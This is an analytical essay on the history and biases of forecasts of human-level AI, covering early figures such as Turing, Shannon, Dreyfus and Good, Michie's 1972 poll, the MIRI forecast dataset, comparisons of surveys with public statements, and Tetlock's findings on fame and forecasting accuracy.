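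Even careful surveys can produce unstable dates. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in successive rounds, while the organisers reworded the question and the panel's membership changed. A ten-year difference between Michie's poll and a later survey with different wording and respondents therefore means little.

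### Individual doubters and hedgers

Alan Turing made one of the longest-range early forecasts. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, the mathematician Max Newman asked when a machine would stand a chance in Turing's imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a human, if the questioners could ask anything they liked. Turing thought it would take at least a hundred years. His better-known forecast, from 1950, looked only about fifty years ahead, but it concerned a much easier version in which the machine had to fool an average questioner some of the time after five minutes. A machine that could survive unlimited questioning would be close to human-level AI in intellectual work. Turing expected one no earlier than 2052, so his forecast will prove too cautious if such a machine arrives before then and cannot be wrong in the other direction.

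The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was less cautious than he seems when quoted briefly. His 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* described a partnership, lasting until machines could manage alone, in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

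On those figures, the partnership would end between 1975 and 2465. Licklider was much less certain than Simon, yet his range begins five years before Simon's deadline of 1980. The Air Force group also arrived at 1980, so Simon was not alone in naming that year, though the group was forecasting a smaller achievement than "any work that a man can do".

Claude Shannon is difficult to classify. Mitchell counts his 1961 remark about a robot within 10 or 15 years as overconfident, while Muehlhauser treats him as the leading early sceptic within the field, mainly because of what Shannon said at a panel discussion that same year and wrote in 1963.

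At the panel discussion, Shannon said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success". Computers were good at long calculations and bad at recognising patterns, making judgments and having insights. He suspected that these tasks would require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. Designing one might be "very difficult for humans". Today's neural networks fit this description rather well, although they run on fairly conventional digital hardware. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets in the next decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. He thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

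Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not think human-level AI plausible within a few decades. That is a reasonable reading of the 1963 article, but "a long way" doesn't specify a date, and the robot remark counts against it. Shannon doubted that the existing methods were enough, but he also expected "remarkable advances" within ten or twenty years from programs that used rules of thumb, and he warned that prophecies about technology were usually too conservative.

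Shannon's description of his colleagues may be more useful than his own opinion. He recalled a chart by his friend Ed Moore, a mathematician, that ranked computer scientists by how much they thought computers resembled brains or could think. The far right saw computers as "glorified slide rules", and the far left thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center". If Moore was right, Shannon, despite all these doubts, was still more sympathetic to the idea of thinking machines than the typical computer scientist. This is one person's impression, and the chart ranked attitudes rather than predicted dates, but it is the only surviving hint of how general opinion was distributed in 1961.

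John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, gave the main talk at the same event. McCarthy told him that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing computer might eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. However, Pierce had opened his talk by saying he was no expert on computers, so his doubts are poor evidence of what AI researchers thought.

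The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much more detailed case against the optimists in his 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people rely on abilities that the programs of the day lacked, such as a chess player's ability to notice the promising part of the board without counting through every move. He thought that the field's early successes on simple problems gave no assurance that the same methods would work on harder ones. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor, but after reading it he judged that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He acknowledges that he read it already knowing what happened in the next fifty years. Histories of the field disagree about Dreyfus, and McCorduck's gave Muehlhauser the impression that AI researchers had been right to ignore him.

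Dreyfus made mistakes too. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his arguments applied only to a computer programmed with the explicit rules and symbols of 1960s AI. Taken literally, many of these claims have proved false, because digital computers now recognise images and hold conversations. His opponents also enjoyed his 1967 chess loss to Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after he had emphasised how badly computers played.

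The report is also limited as evidence about premise 2 because Dreyfus was an outsider criticizing the field's methods, and he did not give a date for human-level AI. It shows that a careful reader in 1965 could have found good reasons for doubt. But Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of them privately agreed with Dreyfus.

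Other early critics made weaker arguments. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never seems to explain why the same objection wouldn't apply to the human brain. People who ignored the critics in 1961 may have done so because some of their arguments were poor.

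John McCarthy was the most prominent AI researcher to give a very wide range. In 1977 a reporter quoted him as saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs", that the recipe was "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser found no earlier source, but McCarthy had written in the spring of 1972 that the goal might take five hundred years or only five. By 1978 he was also giving the range for domestic robots, so it had become something of a stock answer.

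McCarthy was vague because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a programme that would probably produce it "in a specific time", as he wrote in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo about research policy. He called progress in the theory of AI "disappointingly slow", though no worse than in genetics before the structure of DNA was discovered. He was still confident that machines would ultimately be able to do any intellectual task that people can.

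A range of five to 500 years is too wide to show much about what McCarthy thought likely. If he considered every year in the range equally probable, he gave human-level AI about a 3 percent chance of arriving within 20 years (15 ÷ 495). If he considered every doubling of the time equally probable, so that 5 to 10 years was as likely as 50 to 100, the chance was about 30 percent (log 4 ÷ log 100). The first reading would make him a firm sceptic, while the second would make him about as hopeful as the experts in Michie's poll, 27 percent of whom chose 20 years or less.

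### How much the poll reveals about 1960

The best objection to this argument is that its strongest evidence, Michie's poll, dates from 1972. Muehlhauser knew of no earlier survey of AI experts on this question. By 1972 the field had been through more than fifteen years of disappointment. In 1966 an official US committee had reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was in prospect, and the government had cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill submitted a very critical review of AI in 1972. Experts who had lived through this could easily have been more cautious than they were in 1960.

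Only one of the 63 experts in Michie's poll chose a horizon short enough to fit Simon's date of 1980. The poll cannot show whether few experts had ever believed in that date or many had and then changed their minds, and these possibilities have opposite implications for premise 2. Simon was unrepresentative from the start if few had believed it, but if many had, he was representative of his colleagues in 1960 and they abandoned the forecast before later writers forgot it.

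At least one expert did change his mind in this way. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. This assumed that someone would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that the resulting explosion of science would come in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good was as optimistic as Simon around 1960, although he is not on the familiar list, and between 1959 and 1970 his central date became about 15 years later. An expert who revised their forecast the same way would have chosen 20 years in Michie's poll, so the 16 people who gave that answer could include several who had once expected human-level AI by 1980.

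Muehlhauser's reading of the early literature doesn't settle the matter, because the vast majority of early AI publications don't discuss how soon human-level AI might arrive. He suggests that most of the field may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to put its views in writing. This is plausible, since a researcher who thinks a goal is a century away has little reason to say so in a paper about proving theorems. But a researcher who agreed with Simon had no need to repeat him either, and might have kept quiet to avoid sounding foolish.

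The surviving statements from AI researchers are mostly optimistic. Muehlhauser searched for AI scientists other than Shannon who had doubted rapid progress before about 1968 and found none. He guesses that McCarthy's expectations in the earliest years were similar to those of Simon and Minsky. Turing died in 1954, before the field had a name, and Pierce and Dreyfus did not work in it. If premise 2 means that experts shared Simon's timetable, it is wrong about 1972 but may well be right about the small group of people who were building AI programs in 1960.

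## Why early dates are more likely to be stated and collected

Muehlhauser guessed that the sceptics of the 1960s had less reason than the optimists to put their views in writing. This would be an example of publication bias, in which published forecasts differ from the ones people hold because some views are more likely than others to become public. The way someone collects forecasts can then skew the record further. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect the collected forecasts to favour early dates.

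### Five reasons to expect a bias

People rarely state what they think everyone already believes. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect public opinion. Many AI forecasts appear in books and articles whose authors want to surprise the reader, so an unusual date is more likely to get into print than an ordinary one. But this favors extremely late dates as well as early ones. It makes the recorded dates too early overall only if early dates are more unusual than late ones, or if something else keeps late ones out of the record.

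Worry about AI could make early dates more likely to be stated. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has a more urgent reason to write about what it will do to society than someone who expects it in a hundred years, and a publisher has more reason to take the book.

Collectors also tend to miss reverse predictions, statements that AI will not have arrived by a given date. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules of the bet, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), state both men's positions in consecutive sentences. Yet the MIRI dataset, a collection of published AI forecasts, originally contained a prediction by Kurzweil and none by Kapor. The omission is odd because the bet was on Kapor's statement. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) credits him with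 predicting that no computer would pass by 2029, and describes Kurzweil as disputing it.

The same habit can produce strange dates from group questions. The dataset's compilers found a group whose members had apparently said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. They recorded the "within 70 years" answers as forecasts of 70 years and left out the rest. This removed the pessimists and assigned a 70-year horizon to anyone who privately expected AI in 20. If the question had been about 30 years, that person would have been recorded as forecasting AI in 30.

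Even a careful collector can't record a prediction that AI won't arrive by a certain date if nobody makes one. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five will write about something else. If we take the middle of each decade as the author's date, the median is 2050 for all ten authors but 2025 for the forecasts in their books, even though nobody has concealed or misrecorded anything.

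The last reason is that the field attracts people who were optimistic about AI before they knew much about it, since a student who thinks machine intelligence is hopeless is unlikely to spend a career on it. AI researchers also make far more forecasts than other people do. Of the 41 statements in the MIRI dataset from 2000 onwards, 29 come from people who work on AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that the researchers' optimism would not bias the record if every group made forecasts at the same rate.

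### How the MIRI dataset was made

The 95 predictions that Google DeepMind's safety paper cites against AI forecasters appear to be the original dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser and the institute commissioned and paid for the dataset, according to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala reported in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) that 95 of these gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

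Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50 percent chance if the forecaster named one. When an entry summarised the opinions of many experts, he used the median answer. Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists therefore became one forecast, with the same weight as Armstrong's own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer believed when he released the data. Because the dataset had only a handful of other forecasts from before 1980, counting the poll once almost hid the best evidence about early opinion.

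AI Impacts later reviewed the entries one by one. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the group removed survey summaries, duplicates, forecasts that were not about general AI, and entries collected in a biased way that could not be corrected. If one person had made several forecasts within ten years, it kept only one. Grace noted in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec all appeared at least twice in the original. AI Impacts also added some forecasts that the first search had missed, for a total of 65.

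By Armstrong's method of reading the statements, the median date was 2030 both before and after this large clean-up. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year in which each of the same 65 statements implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, which gave a median of 2037.

Both methods can produce misleading dates. Armstrong's could treat "within about 100 years" as a range and record it as 50 years, but record "in about 100 years" as 100, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. With AI Impacts' method, someone who remarks that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting it for 3000. A seven-year difference between two sets of AI forecasts could therefore come entirely from how someone interpreted them.

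### Whose forecasts it contains

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts into four categories. He lists 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who formed a close circle in the 1990s, 23 from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 from everyone else. These add up to 75 rather than 65, so the last figure is probably a misprint for 19. That would also fit his statement that the first three groups account for about 70 percent of the forecasts, since their combined 46 is 71 percent of 65 but only 61 percent of 75.

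The groups were also close to the people who collected the predictions. The futurists had met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was a regular. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Wang and Potter were working for MIRI, and much of what they found was readily available to them. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine learning community would have found a fairly different set. He also found several forecasts that qualified for the collection but weren't in it, and says that its makers often worked without the original sources.

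Kruel's interviews are part of a collection of volunteered forecasts, but his interviewees only partly volunteered theirs. He emailed experts a list of questions and, according to *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, asked for permission to publish the answers. Unlike the author of a book, the interviewees didn't choose the subject, but they knew that their names might appear next to their dates. The group was varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the veteran AI researcher Nils Nilsson and a historian. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 27 of them in the collection, four more than Muehlhauser does, perhaps because some also belonged to the futurist circle and Muehlhauser counted each person once. By either count, Kruel's interviews supplied more than a third of the collection.

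### Surveys compared with public statements

If people who volunteer forecasts expect earlier dates than people who keep quiet, a survey of similar people should produce later dates. Surveys have selection bias too, but less of the kinds that AI Impacts describes. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people generally agree to take part before they see the question about human-level AI. People with no strong message are therefore much more likely to answer a survey than to write a book.

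AI Impacts compared six surveys from 2005 to 2012 with statements by roughly similar people in the MIRI dataset. It divided AI researchers into those who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the rest. The participant numbers below come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015).

| Survey | People surveyed | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
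| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers outside AGI | Part of 37 | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | Part of 37 | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Future of Humanity Institute conference, 2011 | 35 | 2050 | 2033 to 2062 | Within range |
| Bruce Klein's online poll, 2007 | 888 | 2050 | 2030 to 2062 | Within range |
| AI@50, a Dartmouth anniversary conference, 2006 | Not given | 2056 | 2051 to 2062 | Within range |
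| William Bainbridge's technology survey, 2005 | 26 | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

The four exact differences average just under ten years, in the expected direction. AI Impacts has variously summarised the result as "on the order of a decade", as 0 to 2 decades, and as less than a decade of bias in the median. It also rightly called the comparison "rough and non-rigorous".

The largest difference, 23 years, depends on a group of six people. The participants in Bainbridge's survey had contributed to reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology and related subjects, and few of them worked on AI, so AI Impacts compared them with the people in the MIRI dataset who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The comparison uses a median of 2062 for that group, but elsewhere on the same page AI Impacts gives the group's median since 2000 as 2101. If 2101 is right, Bainbridge's participants gave dates 16 years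 earlier than the people who volunteered statements, and the average of the four differences is zero.

Kruel's interviews raise a different problem, because AI Impacts counted them on both sides of the comparison. The dataset has 16 statements since 2000 from AI researchers outside AGI, and Kruel interviewed 13 such people who are in the dataset. If all 13 are among the 16, the eleven-year difference in the first row comes from the other three statements or from small differences in how AI Impacts read the answers. The overlap could be about as large for AGI researchers, since Kruel's interviews could account for 10 of their 13 statements. This overlap should make any real difference look smaller than it is.

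Survey participants also answered different questions. Those at the 2009 conference estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test. Kruel asked about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no catastrophe interrupted progress. Bainbridge asked when the knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the human brain would exist, which could be years before anyone built it. Two of the medians are also less exact than they look. The AI@50 median was "more than 50 years", which was converted to 2056, and Klein's was somewhere between 2030 and 2050.

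The table also compares calendar years, although people made the statements over at least twelve years. If one person said "thirty years" in 2000 and another said it in 2012, their horizons would be the same but their dates would be twelve years apart. This could enlarge or hide a difference between groups, depending on when each group made its statements. Another error probably makes the predicted dates look later than people expected. When an author says that AI will exist by 2060 because the book is about 2060, AI Impacts has to record 2060, even if the author expected AI much sooner.

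These figures are consistent with an early bias of about a decade among people who volunteered forecasts in the 2000s, but also with no bias. A bias of thirty or forty years would fit them less well, since it should show up even in a comparison this crude.

### How much earlier the enthusiasts' dates are

Surveys can't correct for the tendency of optimists to join the field, because most of them sample people already in it. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80 percent were aimed at AI or AGI researchers. The way to look for this bias is to compare groups that are more and less committed to the field's goal.

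In the MIRI dataset, the median date predicted since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, a gap of 18 years. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows that the gap is only about five years between the most optimistic members of each group, but sixty years or more between the most pessimistic.

AI Impacts had not checked whether AGI researchers predicted earlier dates because they made their forecasts earlier. Kruel's interviews suggest that this isn't the explanation, because he asked everyone roughly the same question within about two years. The median was 2031 for his AGI researchers and 2062 for the others, though these medians come from about ten and about thirteen people, respectively.

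A larger poll found a smaller gap. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives results from 2012 and 2013 for several groups who were asked when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among the enthusiasts at two AGI conferences, 2048 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence. The response rates were 65, 43 and 10 percent respectively, so the Greek figure represents a small minority of the members, and people with little interest in the subject may have been the most likely to ignore the email. AI Impacts also gives a median of 2040 for a fourth group, the 100 most-cited AI authors, which is the same as for the enthusiasts. But all three dates it lists for these authors match the dates for the four groups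 combined, so they may be a copying error.

AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more. They study general intelligence, while a computer vision specialist may not have considered the question before being asked. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could explain the gap, and therefore treats the gap as an upper limit on the bias. By that reasoning, self-selection makes AGI researchers' dates at most two decades too early, or at most one decade if the later poll is more reliable.

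### Early dates that people kept to themselves

Researchers have had at least two reasons to publicise later dates more than early ones. They didn't want to look foolish or to encourage competitors. AI Impacts, however, knew of no compelling reason why people would do this.

Before the mid-1970s, the pressure was mostly to give early dates. Patrick Winston, director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". This suggests that some of the optimists stated earlier dates than they believed, which is a stronger effect than any on AI Impacts' list.

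The surviving numbers point the same way. The corrected MIRI dataset contains six forecasts from before 1980, and all six have horizons shorter than thirty years. In Michie's 1972 poll, 17 of the 63 experts chose 20 years or less. If we again spread the 20 who chose 50 years evenly between 20 and 50, about 24 of the 63 expected human-level AI within thirty years. The chance that six experts picked at random from that group would all be among the 24 is:

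(24 ÷ 63)⁶ ≈ 0.003, or about 1 in 330

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. A strong publication bias would produce it, but most of the six forecasts are older than the poll, so experts may have changed their minds in between. Several of the forecasters also knew and influenced one another, so their agreement is less surprising.

In the years after the poll, predicting an early date became a risk to a researcher's reputation. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984, at the panel discussion that introduced the term "AI winter", he urged his colleagues to prevent one "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public". This gave anyone in the audience who privately expected human-level AI by 2000 a good reason not to tell a journalist.

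Muehlhauser counted only three individual forecasts in the collection between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three came from extrapolating computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. A date may have been safer to publish if it came from a calculation. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Moravec in 1988 as confident of computers with "humanlike abilities by around 2010".

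The silence could mean that researchers were hiding early dates, that they no longer had any, or that Wang and Potter didn't look in the right places. A survey would help decide between these explanations, but Muehlhauser knew of none between 1972 and 2005. The warnings against overclaiming suggest that the published record for these years contains too few early dates, but no measurement confirms this.

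If many researchers in the 2000s and early 2010s had been hiding early dates to protect their reputations, anonymous surveys should have given earlier medians than public statements did. In the four exact comparisons, only Kruel's AGI researchers gave an earlier median, by two years, and his interviews weren't anonymous. (Bainbridge's participants would be a second case if 2101 is the correct figure, but few of them were AI researchers with a reputation in the field to protect.) In 2016 a survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences gave medians of 2056 or later. These results show no sign of a large group of researchers who secretly expected human-level AI soon.

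However, a survey of the whole field could easily miss the few well-placed people who had strategic reasons to stay silent. A participant in a later online discussion recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The speakers reportedly took early dates for human-level AI seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that speaking openly would convince other organisations that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of a confidential talk, and it doesn't include the dates the speakers had in mind. But it does show how an early forecast could influence funding decisions without ever reaching the people who collect predictions.

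Views can reach the public late even when nobody wants to hide them. People who worked on an Open Philanthropy report about how quickly AI might advance say they had its basic model by December 2021. The report came out about two months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so to a suspicious reader it looked as if the authors had waited until early dates were respectable. Those involved say they spent the intervening year on revisions and expert review.

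By the mid-2020s, the best-known public forecasts gave much earlier dates than surveys did. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the warnings from leaders of AI laboratories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the same panel's answers, from April and May 2026, to a question about AGI. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 75 percent chance by 2065.

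The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50 percent and 75 percent points, or about 2057. The laboratory leaders who expect AGI within one to four years therefore expect it more than 25 years earlier than the median expert on the panel. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since most of a panel might take some time to agree that AGI had arrived.

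Collectors are likely to preserve the leaders' dates and lose the panel's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) says it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". In September 2026 it had eleven entries, including forecasts by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It is fairer than an archive of errors because it also keeps predictions that came true, but it will not include a little-known researcher's unremarkable date.

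The gap between the leaders and the panel measures how unusual the leaders' views are, not how accurate they are. The leaders chose to work in AI and run companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm, but they also see new systems before anyone else. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes them as too optimistic but "among the most right about recent progress".

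A panel that represents expert opinion well can still underestimate how fast AI will progress. In the same 2026 survey, the experts' median prediction was that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

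## Which forecasts are repeated and which are forgotten

Writers who want an old AI forecast rarely search a dataset for one. They usually take a quotation from someone else's work, so a forecast lasts only if people keep quoting it. This survivorship bias can distort the record even if there is no bias in which forecasts people state or collect. For example, I. J. Good appears at least twice in the original MIRI dataset, so the collectors did find him, but he is not on the familiar list.

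### What six texts repeat

The table below compares six texts that mention AI forecasts from before 1975. Mitchell's critical paper, Muehlhauser's study and AGIRecord's list of failed predictions were mentioned earlier. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports their own poll of experts and reviews earlier polls. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda for AI forecasting. *On the difficulties of acquiring mathematical experience* (2013) is about mathematics education, and is included to show that these forecasts are quoted well outside AI research.

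| Text | Early forecasts it repeats | Source it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | The Navy on the perceptron (1958), Simon's twenty years (1960), Shannon's robot (1961), Minsky's generation (1967) | A separate reference for each |
| AGIRecord | Simon on chess (1957), Simon's twenty years | Later printings, from 1958 and 1965 |
| *On the difficulties of acquiring mathematical experience* | Minsky's generation | Minsky's 1967 book |
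| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | Michie's poll (1972) | Michie's own report |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Michie's poll, and a supposed poll at Dartmouth in the 1950s | Michie's own report for the first, Muehlhauser for the second |
| Muehlhauser | All four items on the familiar list, several by Good, Minsky's 1961 remark, Michie's poll | Mostly the originals |

The table is an illustration. Nobody drew these six texts at random, and a different six would give different counts.

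Simon's twenty-year forecast, Minsky's one-generation forecast and Michie's poll of 63 experts, whose median answer was 50 years, each appear in three of the six texts. Later writers have therefore not forgotten the poll, but the three texts that include it are all studies of forecasting. Mitchell and the mathematics paper cite old forecasts to support a claim about AI itself, and both quote optimists. A general reader is therefore likely to come across Simon's and Minsky's forecasts well before Michie's poll.

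The sourcing is better than the misquotations of these forecasts would suggest. Only one entry depends on a later account, and that account is wrong. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that attendees at the Dartmouth conference, which they date to 1958 instead of 1956, answered a poll about future progress. They cite Muehlhauser, but he dates the earliest known survey to 1972. They may have been thinking of AI@50, the 2006 anniversary conference, where the audience voted on such questions.

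The mathematics paper calls Minsky's 1967 book the "founding manifesto" of AI and treats his forecast as propaganda for winning military funding. The book is a textbook on the theory of computation, and the forecast appears on its second page. The paper argues that AI had delivered none of its early promises, citing the poor quality of Google Translate and websites' use of CAPTCHA puzzles to keep programs out. Machines have since become good at translation and at reading distorted letters, so those examples are out of date. Writers can still quote Minsky's forecast, though, because its deadline has passed.

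### What citation counts can show

The 1973 paper by Firschein and colleagues contains the figures Muehlhauser gives for Michie's poll. On 30 May 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library listed one citation for the paper.

The single citation understates how much people used the paper. A library of this kind counts only the citations it can match in the works it covers, which leaves out many books, old reports and websites. It would probably miss Muehlhauser's study, which is a web page. Citations of Michie's report in *Nature* for the same poll also don't add to the count for Firschein and colleagues.

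By contrast, citation totals would greatly exaggerate how often anyone repeats the famous forecasts, because Minsky's sentence is in a textbook that people mostly cite for its mathematics, and Simon's is in books about management. The totals would also miss everyone who quotes the forecasts without a reference. A fair comparison would require searching one large body of text for Simon's and Minsky's wording and for any mention of the poll. The single citation is a sign of neglect, but without such a search we can't tell how many times more often people repeat the famous forecasts.

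### Boldness alone

In 1962, Good made a forecast bolder than anything Simon said about machines in general, so it is a useful test of whether people remember the boldest forecasts.

Good reasoned that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With much more money, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and with a little more, "the baby Newton and better". They could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one, which would set off "an explosive development in science". He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and estimated the cost at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

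Good predicted something beyond human-level AI within sixteen years, while Simon in 1960 allowed twenty years for machines that could do any work a man can do. Good named a year, and the forecast failed. It is still not among the best-known AI forecasts, so boldness and a missed date are not enough to make a forecast famous.

Later writers on AI usually cite Good for his 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. In the same article, as Muehlhauser notes, Good called it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century. This forecast also failed, and it has attracted much less attention than the definition.

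People who quote Good probably leave out his missed deadline because they want to explain how machines might design better machines, and the deadline would distract from that. Sceptics could cite the missed deadline, but they already have Simon's one-sentence forecast, and Simon won a Nobel prize. Good's guess is harder to quote because it comes at the end of a passage about lizards and babies and begins "For what it is worth".

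The vote at AI@50 suggests that a forecast is also more likely to be repeated if it has a name attached. The audience, which included many prominent researchers as well as graduate students, voted by wireless handset. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they were asked for the earliest date by which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Six people, 5 percent of the voters, chose "within 10 years", a date that passed in 2016. Their forecast was roughly as bold as the disputed quotation in *Life*, but there are no words to quote and nobody can attach a name to it.

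We can also compare forecasts by the same author. Minsky's 1961 remark that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime is as short as his 1967 forecast and at least as dramatic, but in the table only Muehlhauser repeats it. The word "may" and the distant date make it useless as an example of failure. Simon's 1960 economic forecasts, which held up rather well, are also missing from the familiar list.

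These comparisons involve only a few cases and can't separate every influence. But they fit a simple account in which a forecast is easy to repeat if it is short and made by someone famous, and a missed date makes it useful to someone arguing that experts are too optimistic. Correct or hedged forecasts don't support that argument.

### Fame and accuracy

If people mostly repeat forecasts by famous experts, it matters whether those experts forecast as well as their colleagues. The best data on this come from politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for about twenty years and had analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions by 2003, according to *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview about his book *Expert Political Judgment*.

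*Expert Political Judgment* describes Tetlock's method. Each question had three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them by likelihood. Tetlock then scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measured whether outcomes that an expert called 10 percent likely happened about 10 percent of the time. Discrimination measured how far the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. Because Tetlock had asked the questions himself and kept the answers, he could compare prominent experts with obscure ones without relying on what anybody remembered.

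Experience and subject knowledge made little difference, but style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who fits everything into one big idea, and "fox", for someone who draws on many small ones and changes their mind more readily. Foxes did better on both scores. In the book, Tetlock called it "disconcerting" that experts with better judgment were less attractive to the media (quoted in Phipps, 2010). In the radio interview, he said this was because hedgehogs give better sound bites, while foxes keep adding "but", "however" and "although".

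The relationship is modest. Stafforini, in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, reproduces a passage in which Tetlock gives the correlations. Experts who tended to weigh one side against the other were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less in the limelight (r = 0.28). To see what 0.28 means, suppose that balance and prominence both follow bell curves and that we divide the experts at the median of each. The share of the less balanced half who are also in the more prominent half is then:

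½ + arcsin(0.28) ÷ π ≈ 0.59

Someone who quoted only the more prominent half would therefore take 59 percent of their quotations from the less balanced experts and 41 percent from the more balanced ones. The distortion is real but not huge. Tetlock also thought causation ran both ways, since overconfident experts may seek attention as well as attract it.

The direct link between fame and accuracy is even weaker. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on Tetlock's results, reports that none of the experts' background characteristics had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy. Fame came closest, with a "mild negative correlation". People stated Tetlock's finding more strongly as they repeated it. Time's *Nick Kristof says I get things right* quotes a newspaper column by Kristof that calls fame "the only consistent predictor".

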